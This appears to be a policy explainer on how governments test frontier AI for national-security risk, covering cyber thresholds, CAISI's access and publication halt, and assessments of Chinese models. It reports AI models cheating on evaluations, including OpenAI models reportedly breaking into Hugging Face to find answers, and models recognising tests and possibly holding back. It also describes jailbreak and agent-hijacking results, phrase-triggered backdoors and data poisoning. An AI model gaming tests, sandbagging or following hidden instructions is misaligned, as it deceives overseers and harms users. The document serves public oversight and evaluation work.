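A published cyber test could show attackers what to aim for. That is a good reason to keep the test tasks secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the threshold secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that officials could state which categories of capability count, what standard of evidence applies and how the NSA director decides, while keeping technical details classified. Five Democratic senators made a similar request on August 3, asking for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked how a developer could appeal. OpenAI published the wording of its own cyber threshold before the order, with no obvious benefit to hackers.

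### The levels companies set for themselves

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of a company threshold in use. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level. That doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

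By September 1 OpenAI had firmer evidence from expert-led tests. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards and tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Crossing the company's highest cyber threshold therefore delayed Astra's release and changed its terms, but didn't prevent it. OpenAI judged, without giving a numerical standard, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

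That vagueness is normal in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as blocking 99% of attempts to get round them. Google DeepMind linked its critical levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but didn't define the phrase. OpenAI did give a figure for AI that improves itself, setting the threshold at a generational advance in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

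The scores measure written promises, and a company may be more careful than its documents require. AI developers also lack the decades of accidents that aviation has learned from. But vague promises make it hard for a government to predict what a company will do. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to consider their competitors' practices. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without them. Companies revise these documents often, so the clause may have changed since. It follows the logic of marginal risk, and Raman and colleagues object that this logic lets every developer justify its own risks by pointing to the developer before it.

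### Estimated risk and "intolerable" harm

A risk threshold combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be:

Risk = likelihood × severity

A limit on the probability of harm of a given severity is the most direct way to express what governments care about. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody has good statistics on events that have never happened. Stelling and colleagues found no company that stated the risk it would tolerate in this form, though some had defined the severity. xAI set its line for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI set its line for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An attack that killed 500 people would clearly pass the first line and probably not the second.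 Neither company said what probability of such an event it would accept.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and 27 countries and the EU said they would set thresholds too. In response, Raman and colleagues proposed that officials act when a model substantially increases risk, without waiting for the increase to become severe, because estimates are uncertain and some harms are irreversible. They also think thresholds should be precise enough that two evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

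They disagree with current practice mainly over safeguards, arguing that some thresholds should ignore safeguards completely because they consider nearly all of them unreliable. OpenAI relied on the opposite view when it decided to release Astra, that good enough safeguards make a Critical model safe to sell. Which view is right depends on how well the safeguards withstand determined attackers over months of use, which a test before release can only partly measure. A sensible compromise would be to count safeguards for closed models, which the developer can monitor and withdraw, and ignore them for open-weight ones.

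Raman and colleagues go further for open-weight models and suggest a limit about halfway to human expert level. The American framework, by contrast, reportedly exempts open models altogether. The limit Raman and colleagues suggest would be very strict if officials applied it to written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test it would be about 11%, a quarter of the leading model's score. Models with high scores gave novices little help in the laboratory, so a limit that low would probably block many models that pose no serious biological danger.

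Raman and colleagues also count mass discrimination, economic disruption and unwelcome changes to social norms as potentially intolerable. These harms build up over millions of uses, so a threshold designed for a single catastrophe can miss them.

### One model under two rules

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of its bad advice. That gives 100 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that 200 people a year try to use it for a biological attack that would kill 10,000, and that the model raises each one's chance of success by 5 in 100,000. That adds about a 1% chance of a successful attack each year (200 × 0.00005), which is also 100 expected deaths.

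The two rules in this example are also invented. The safety rule allows two deaths per million users per year, and the security rule allows a 0.1% yearly chance of any event that kills more than 1,000 people.

| | Safety rule | Security rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who could cause or suffer the harm | 100 million users | 200 would-be attackers |
| Yearly chance for each | 1 in 1 million | 5 in 100,000 |
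| Deaths each time | 1 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Limit | 2 deaths per million users | 0.1% chance of a mass-casualty event |
| This model | 1 death per million users | 1% chance |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The model easily passes the safety rule but exceeds the security limit tenfold, although the expected deaths are the same. The argument for the stricter rule is that 10,000 deaths at once could also overwhelm hospitals or start a war, and the total doesn't include that further damage. Someone who cares only about expected deaths would call the two results inconsistent.

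A model's result under one rule can also change while its result under the other stays the same. A filter that stopped 95% of would-be attackers would cut the yearly chance of an attack to 0.05%, and the model would pass the security rule, but users who get bad medical advice would be no safer. If the chatbot instead grew to a billion users at the same error rate, 1,000 of them would die each year, but the model would still pass the safety rule because that rule counts deaths per user. A government worried about total deaths would need a different rule.

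Officials could also check the estimate of 100 deaths a year much more easily than the estimate of an attack. Investigators could in principle count the deaths and notice if the number doubled, though tracing a death to a chatbot would be difficult. Attacks would be too rare to check this way. If the chance of an attack were 1% a year, ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time. At the permitted 0.1%, that would happen 99% of the time. A decade without an attack would therefore barely help officials tell an acceptable model from one with ten times the permitted risk.

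### National risk registers

Governments already compare rare catastrophes with common accidents in national risk registers. Britain's register, the public version of a classified assessment, plots a bad but plausible version of each danger, called the reasonable worst-case scenario, on a grid. One axis shows how likely the scenario is within a set number of years, and the other shows its impact, including deaths and economic cost. Both axes use broad bands, so two dangers in the same square can differ severalfold in likelihood or impact. The grid ranks dangers, which helps ministers decide what to prepare for but not whether a particular model is too capable.

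Australia has no national assessment of this kind, so a group of researchers used the British method and asked 64 experts in AI and governance about five AI threats: unreliable AI agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of open-weight models, wider access to dangerous capabilities, and loss of control. The first two need no attacker, so the researchers' idea of national security was broader than the American one. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) summarises their findings.

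The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities first. They thought it 40% to 50% likely to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years. If it did, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage a year. They gave loss of control a 10% to 20% chance. The researchers used the British assessment as a benchmark and concluded that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequences. They rated all five AI threats above terrorist attacks on public transport.

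These comparisons are weaker than they sound. "Moderate" harm began at about ten deaths or A$20 million, and a single cyberattack could cost more than that. The Australian experts estimated the likelihood of passing this fairly low threshold and estimated severity separately, whereas a British entry gives the likelihood of the bad scenario itself. British officials also assessed pandemics and terrorism for Britain, while AI specialists, who may be more worried about AI than most people, assessed it for Australia. Finally, the experts had to estimate the likelihood of loss of control without a long historical record like the one for pandemics.

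The survey is still a useful record of what informed people feared in 2025. Depending on the threat, 78% to 93% of them thought the government's measures were inadequate. The researchers made their scenarios available so that security agencies could repeat the exercise. The answers might well differ now, because the survey came out months before any model had completed a simulated network attack from start to finish.

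## What evidence can officials see, and who can check it?

Officials can apply a threshold only if they can find out what a model can do, but others hold most of the evidence. Developers decide who sees a model before release, intelligence agencies protect their sources, and victims of attacks may prefer not to disclose them. Outsiders see even less, so they often can't tell whether an official judgement is right.

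### Who controls the evidence

| Evidence | Who controls it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model before release | The developer | The developer may change the model after the test or leave too little time for testing |
| A version without safeguards | The developer | It says little about ordinary customers, and any remaining refusals look like inability |
| Company reports | The developer | The company chooses what to measure and what to publish |
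| Intelligence | Intelligence agencies | It covers only the attackers they manage to watch, and few people may see the sources |
| Incidents | The victim, developer or tester | People report only what they notice and are willing to admit |

To remove a model's safeguards, a developer may switch off the separate programs that block dangerous requests, and may also retrain the model to stop refusing. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a Chinese model with American ones. The testers ran the American models with "system-level safeguards" disabled to reduce refusals, but the models could still refuse some requests. If a model refuses one step of a long attack, the whole attack may fail. Testers can't tell from the score whether the model refused or lacked the ability, so they have to read the transcripts.

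Company reports can contain evidence that no government test would produce, because a developer can watch how millions of customers use its model. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has published all the worrying cases it found or only some of them.

Intelligence can reveal what a hostile state does with a model running on the state's own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. But coverage is uneven, so an agency that watches Chinese hackers closely will find more Chinese attacks, even if another country's hackers use AI just as much.

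Incidents are the best evidence that something can happen, since nobody has to argue about whether a test was realistic, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Britain's AI Security Institute chose to disclose what its agents had done on the live internet in July 2026, but another tester might have missed the episode or kept it private. American procedures for such cases are still at an early stage. In May 2026, two NIST officials gave a presentation, subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space", on how the government might add AI failures to its existing emergency plans (Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*).

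### How American access grew

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their major new models before and after release. The institute soon published the results of tests it ran jointly with its British counterpart. The US institute's staff knew about AI, but other agencies knew far more about weapons and secret hacking methods.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together on subjects including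 nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. That list is longer than the one CAISI now gives as examples of "demonstrable" risks.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's new directions. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which implies that they did not always do so. Officials from other agencies could join the tests and give feedback through TRAINS, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

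The figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because one evaluation could be an afternoon of questions about viruses or a month of simulated attacks, and CAISI has published only a small part of this work. Still, 40 evaluations show that developers were willing to cooperate regularly.

A month later, Trump's Executive Order 14409 assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to measure advanced cyber abilities. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, reports that some officials thought this gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Under its task list, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so it could in principle keep those while the NSA ran the classified ones. But both need the same models from the same companies, often in the same few weeks before release.

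### Access by consent and access by law

Developers give the US government all this access voluntarily. They can refuse to provide a model, provide it late, or withhold the version without safeguards. Refusing might still harm a company, because the government also buys AI systems and controls exports.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). He did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary programme. The agency was still discussing tests with developers that month, according to *Tim Kosiba* (Bennet, 2026).

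A sensible reason to ask for every model is that nobody knows whether a model crosses a threshold until someone tests it. If developers submit only the models they think are dangerous, the NSA will miss the ones they have underestimated. But the NSA's job also includes breaking into foreign computer systems. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software is useful for that work, so the agency may sometimes be tempted to keep a flaw secret when the public would be better off if it were fixed. A developer with customers abroad may also not want them to think that an American spy agency has studied its product first.

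Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, which can ask developers for documents. Under Article 92, the office can also evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. For these evaluations, it can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

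| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | AI Act, Article 92 |
| Usual timing | Before release, and sometimes after | Clearest once the model is on the European market |
| If the developer refuses | No set penalty | Fine, and possibly limits on sale |
| Testers' knowledge of state secrets | Extensive | Limited to what member states share |

The EU and the US have opposite weaknesses. The European Commission has a right to access models, but it has no intelligence service of its own, and member states have kept control of national security. It could force a developer to provide access and still not know which of the model's answers about nuclear weapons were dangerous. In the US, the NSA and the nuclear laboratories would know, but they have to ask the developer for access.

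Legal power also doesn't guarantee good cooperation. Officials can use a legal demand to get a working copy of the model, but the engineers who know how to get the best out of it may be much less helpful than if they had invited the officials in. A test run without their help could easily miss something.

### What a test can miss

A capability test may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and the result can depend heavily on the testing conditions, as it did in the assessment of Kimi K3. The two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, so they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from one set of 41 tasks. They also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It succeeded once, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks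 on its own.

The testers might easily have concluded the opposite. If the model's true success rate is 10%, all ten attempts would fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10). They would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%. A 10% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying.

The other limit is that a model may recognise a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers it thought they were testing it. Bengio and colleagues write that models can increasingly tell tests apart from real use. This is a particular problem for testing propensity, because if a model behaves well after noticing the test, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do when nobody is watching.

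If a model detects that it is being tested, the result can understate or overstate the danger it poses. The model might hold back to avoid restrictions that a high score could bring. It might also attack a simulated company more willingly than a real one because nobody will get hurt, and the test would then overstate the danger from the model as sold. Testers can make simulations more realistic, but the most realistic tests connect to the real internet, which carries its own risks, as UK AISI's incident showed.

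Cheating can also make a score too high. An agent may find the answers online instead of doing the work, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for such answers. A CAISI research blog post discusses cheating. A tester who looks only at the final score won't notice it, so someone has to read the logs, which can be tens of millions of tokens long for one attempt at a large network.

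Evaluators are still working out how to handle these problems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge". UK AISI published technical guidance on gaps in evaluation in October 2026 (Daws 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Because the methods are unsettled, two competent teams could test the same model and reach different conclusions, and only someone who could see both teams' work would know why.

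### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 White House officials made that kind of comparison harder by telling CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the new executive order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's article. CAISI could still test models and share the results with other agencies.

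The centre already lacked stable leadership. In April the administration had removed its director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while still running NIST, and CAISI had no permanent director as of early November.

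Control of the centre also moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, so the White House doesn't seem to have simply taken control against his wishes.

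People disagree about whether the move will help. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, describes critics who worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that a centre closer to the president will get more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

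The critics' worry is hard to test because of the publishing halt. Without falsifying anything, an official who wanted a softer result could choose an easier test, delay a report until the model was on sale, or leave an awkward finding out of a summary for ministers and agency heads. Published methods and dates would make each of these much easier to spot. Congress could also better protect the centre by writing it into law and authorising its funding, which would make it harder for one administration to dismantle. The House Science Committee advanced a bill to do this in June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

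Members of both parties objected to the halt, for somewhat different reasons. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that critical infrastructure needed protection. But he argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and said CAISI had published flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He also noted that the executive order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, so a company might not learn how its own model performed.

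Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 to ask why CAISI had lost two directors, why it had removed documents about its agreements with companies, and why officials had blocked its reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He was most concerned about Chinese propaganda. Trump's AI plan had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the party's positions and to publish the results "as appropriate", but Khanna cited reporting that the latest evaluations left this out. He described Fall as "ousted", while Straight Arrow reports that Fall resigned.

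### What CAISI has published since

The Associated Press overstated the halt when it wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 17, about five weeks after news of the halt (NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on July 23. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. It is asking for public comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

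That list does not appear to include any new report devoted to an American model. Reports on Chinese models still use American results for comparison. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, gives the average score of the most capable American models on The Last Ones without naming them. Readers can learn roughly how far ahead American developers are but can't check whether a particular product is dangerous.

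The difference may have an innocent explanation. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, so a report on it reveals little that a determined attacker couldn't find out, whereas American developers share their unreleased models in confidence. But the published record also fits a less innocent explanation, that a government promoting American AI abroad has an interest in publishing its rivals' weaknesses and keeping quiet about those of its own companies. Even before June, most of CAISI's published evaluations were of Chinese models, so the halt may have changed less than the headlines suggested.

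### Does publishing help attackers?

Attackers can learn from a public result which model to use or steal, and which safeguards to try first. A hostile state can learn how far it has fallen behind. Publishing the details is more dangerous. If testers found a way to make a model design an attack on a power station, the exact method would be useful to attackers. Developers might also share less with a government that published embarrassing findings about them.

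Publishing an assessment does less harm when attackers could find out the same thing themselves. The Kimi K3 assessment revealed, four days before the planned release of the weights, that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. A hacker could have discovered this by asking the model to attack something. The case for withholding findings is stronger for an unreleased model, because only a few people can try it.

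The main argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the records of the Active Site trial and changed the likely explanation for many of the failures in it. UK AISI disclosed the set-up error in Zero Energy, so readers could lower their estimate of the danger. A classified test can contain the same sort of error, but far fewer people could notice it.

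Such errors could do harm, because a test that is too easy might lead the government to restrict a model that hospitals and banks could have used to defend themselves, and one that is too hard might lead it to clear a dangerous model. Defenders also need the results to prepare. Because UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, Britain's NCSC could warn every organisation in the country the same day.

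Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the testing framework, raises a different objection. Marcus quotes her argument that secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption", as well as for avoidable mistakes, when only a few powerful people know the criteria. So far this is a risk rather than a proven case, although secrecy would make such a case hard to find.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the US government crashes cars, publishes the data and sets standards. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because details of AI tests, unlike crash-test ratings, could help someone carry out an attack. Testers could reasonably keep tasks, attack methods and unrepaired flaws secret while publishing a model's overall result, the number of attempts and the main departures from real conditions. UK AISI already does much of this with American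 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Americans who want to read a government's test of those two models currently have to rely on a British one. OpenAI's models keep appearing in these reports, which is some evidence that publication doesn't deter developers from taking part.

### Letting outsiders check secret work

One compromise is to publish general trends without the details. UK AISI did this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined two years of tests. Readers could see that models were improving quickly at biology and hacking without seeing the test questions. But trend reports come out late, and they don't help anyone dispute a decision about a particular model.

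The Federation of American Scientists proposes an outside check on the NSA, in which an assessor would review the evaluation standards and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The Defense Department would choose assessors from the federally funded research centres, which are private or university bodies that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation accepts that this would take extra time and money but considers both manageable.

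This would probably catch technical errors, such as a badly configured network or too few attempts. It would do less to prevent political pressure, because the Defense Department sponsors these centres and includes the NSA. An assessor that depends on the Pentagon for its next contract is much less independent of the people whose work it is checking than it is of OpenAI. Congress could partly address this by having the assessors also report to its intelligence committees, whose members can already see classified material.

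The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models. This is a much easier reform, because the government can say which kinds of organisation qualify without revealing how to attack a network. A regional power company could then check whether it was eligible, and a competitor could object if the government seemed to be favouring its friends.

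Software may eventually give outsiders another way to check secret evidence. According to Executive Gov, CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit whose program PySyft lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing it. Broadly, an outside statistician writes the analysis, the organisation holding the records runs it on its own computers, and only an approved answer comes back. A university team could in principle use this method to recalculate a model's success rate from secret test logs. It would still have to trust that CAISI had supplied all the logs and that the test was a good one.

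## How do governments assess models built in rival states?

Officials can usually test a Chinese model without asking its developer for access. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. A government laboratory can download the weights and run the usual tests of whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. But officials also worry about what a rival's developers or their government might have done to the model, or might do later.

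Governments have five main concerns about models built in rival states. The developer could have trained the model to misbehave in certain circumstances. Users' data could end up in the rival state. The model could give censored or slanted answers. It could have weak safeguards and be available for anyone to download. And businesses could come to depend on technology that a hostile government influences.

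| Concern | How to check | What the check can show | Does the maker matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Search for requests that trigger it | That it exists, but not that it is absent | Yes |
| Data sent abroad | Record network traffic | Whether data leaves your own computers, but not what a foreign company does with it | Yes, if the maker runs the model |
| Slanted answers | Ask political questions in several languages | How often they occur, but not who wanted them | Yes |
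| Weak safeguards | Try to get harmful help or hijack the model | Failure rates | Very little |
| Dependence | Study company records and download counts | How widely firms use the model and how quickly they could replace it | Yes |

### Hidden behaviour and leaked data

A developer could train a model to write secure code for most customers and insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase, such as the name of an American arms company. Inspecting the weights wouldn't easily reveal this, because they are billions of numbers with no readable instructions. Testers can send many requests and look for odd behaviour, but this works badly if the phrase is rare. If one request in a million contains it, a tester who sends 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of including it. Testers can improve the odds by guessing which phrases an enemy would choose, but if they find nothing,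 they may have guessed wrong.

CAISI's tasks include looking for such backdoors, but the summaries of its tests on DeepSeek and Kimi models do not report finding one. Hartford objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the centre's 2025 findings on DeepSeek contained no evidence of malicious behaviour or stolen data. The objection is fair against anyone who cites those findings as proof of sabotage, but the lack of such evidence is only weak evidence that the models are free of backdoors.

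American models could contain planted behaviour too. In the letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish, Budd also warned of "data poisoning" by state actors, in which someone slips harmful examples into a developer's training data. An outsider has to do this without the developer noticing, whereas a rival government might be able to order developers in its own country to do it.

The risk of a data leak depends mostly on where the model runs. If a developer hosts its online service in China, every question a customer asks is sent there. A company can avoid this by running a downloaded copy on its own servers, and its engineers can record all outgoing connections to confirm that no data leaves. However, a downloaded model used as an agent with access to email or the web could still send data out itself.

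CAISI's tests can't show how Chinese companies treat their customers' data. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using the online services of Z.ai or DeepSeek. Only someone with access to those companies' computers could check what happens to customers' data.

### Slanted answers

Political slant is much easier to measure. CAISI asks a model politically sensitive questions and measures what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agree with, on average. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. Its answers in Spanish and Arabic showed little censorship. An American firm using the model in English would therefore see much less slant than a Chinese-speaking user in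 Singapore.

NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. CAISI then enlarged its set of questions, so the scores in the two reports are not directly comparable. Its GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship.

Hartford argues that a model trained on Chinese data, under Chinese censorship law, will naturally reflect Chinese views, and that this is not a security vulnerability. That seems right for a chatbot that sorts refund requests, but it is less convincing when many people use a model to learn about Taiwan, because the slant benefits the Chinese government whether or not anyone at the company intended it. The concern extends beyond the United States. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency paid for *Guided Intelligence*, in which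 Colville, Yang and colleagues use Alibaba's Qwen models and Kimi K2 as case studies.

### Weak safeguards

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on September 30, 2025, compared three of the company's models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the largest gaps between DeepSeek's models and the others were in resistance to attack.

One test covered jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Another test covered hijacking, in which a third party hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on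 American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

These are ordinary safety flaws, and the American models also had them to a lesser degree. A criminal could exploit a badly protected model just as easily if a Canadian company had built it. Hartford attributes the flaws to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, which is plausible.

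Newer results suggest that Chinese models are not always weakly protected. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, it needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American closed models. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks without a stated malicious purpose.

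The comparison is slightly unfair to Z.ai. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, but ran GLM-5.2 without whatever filters Z.ai adds to its own service. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's service might have given different results. But its set-up is realistic for someone who downloads the weights.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

A model with weak safeguards is only as dangerous as its abilities, so CAISI also measures how far Chinese developers trail American ones.

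| Published | Chinese model | Main comparison | Capability | Safeguards or slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | 94% of malicious requests answered, against 8% |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40.0% on CyBench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
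| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind | None reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | 17 of 32 steps on The Last Ones, against 28.5 | Did not prevent attempted cyberattacks |

To combine many tests into one score, CAISI (2026) borrows a method from school examinations, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model gets an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ:

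P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so if V4 Pro has a 20% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 78% chance.

UK AISI and CAISI's preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3 included a test in which models write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never produced an attack that could run any code on the target, the most serious result, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but the assessment gives no comparable refusal rate for American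 models.

The gap is smaller in hacking than in general ability. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports UK AISI's finding that, by July 2026, leading open-weight models had cyber abilities that closed models had reached four to seven months earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai judged its next model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards.

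### Security or commercial rivalry?

Critics suspect that the American government uses security reports to help American companies. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave them good reason when he presented the DeepSeek results as "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI also compared the models' prices and popularity, which don't measure security. Hartford adds that CAISI should have tested more open models, such as Meta's Llama or France's Mistral, to find out whether DeepSeek's models had weaknesses because they were Chinese or because they were open. The report did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but one is too few to answer that question.

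Later policy has mixed the two motives further. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* describes planned trade restrictions on Chinese developers as a way to protect investment in American frontier models. Straight Arrow reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, argued that a crackdown would mainly serve OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly".

Commercial and security motives are sometimes hard to separate, even in principle. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. It reduces the American developer's sales, and it can also give a rival state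 abilities such as advanced hacking sooner than it would otherwise get them.

CAISI's best defence is that it has published results that favour Chinese developers. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%. In 2025 it found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best at similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. It also committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it knew the results. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, the centre called its DeepSeek findings preliminary and said they were not an endorsement of any developer.

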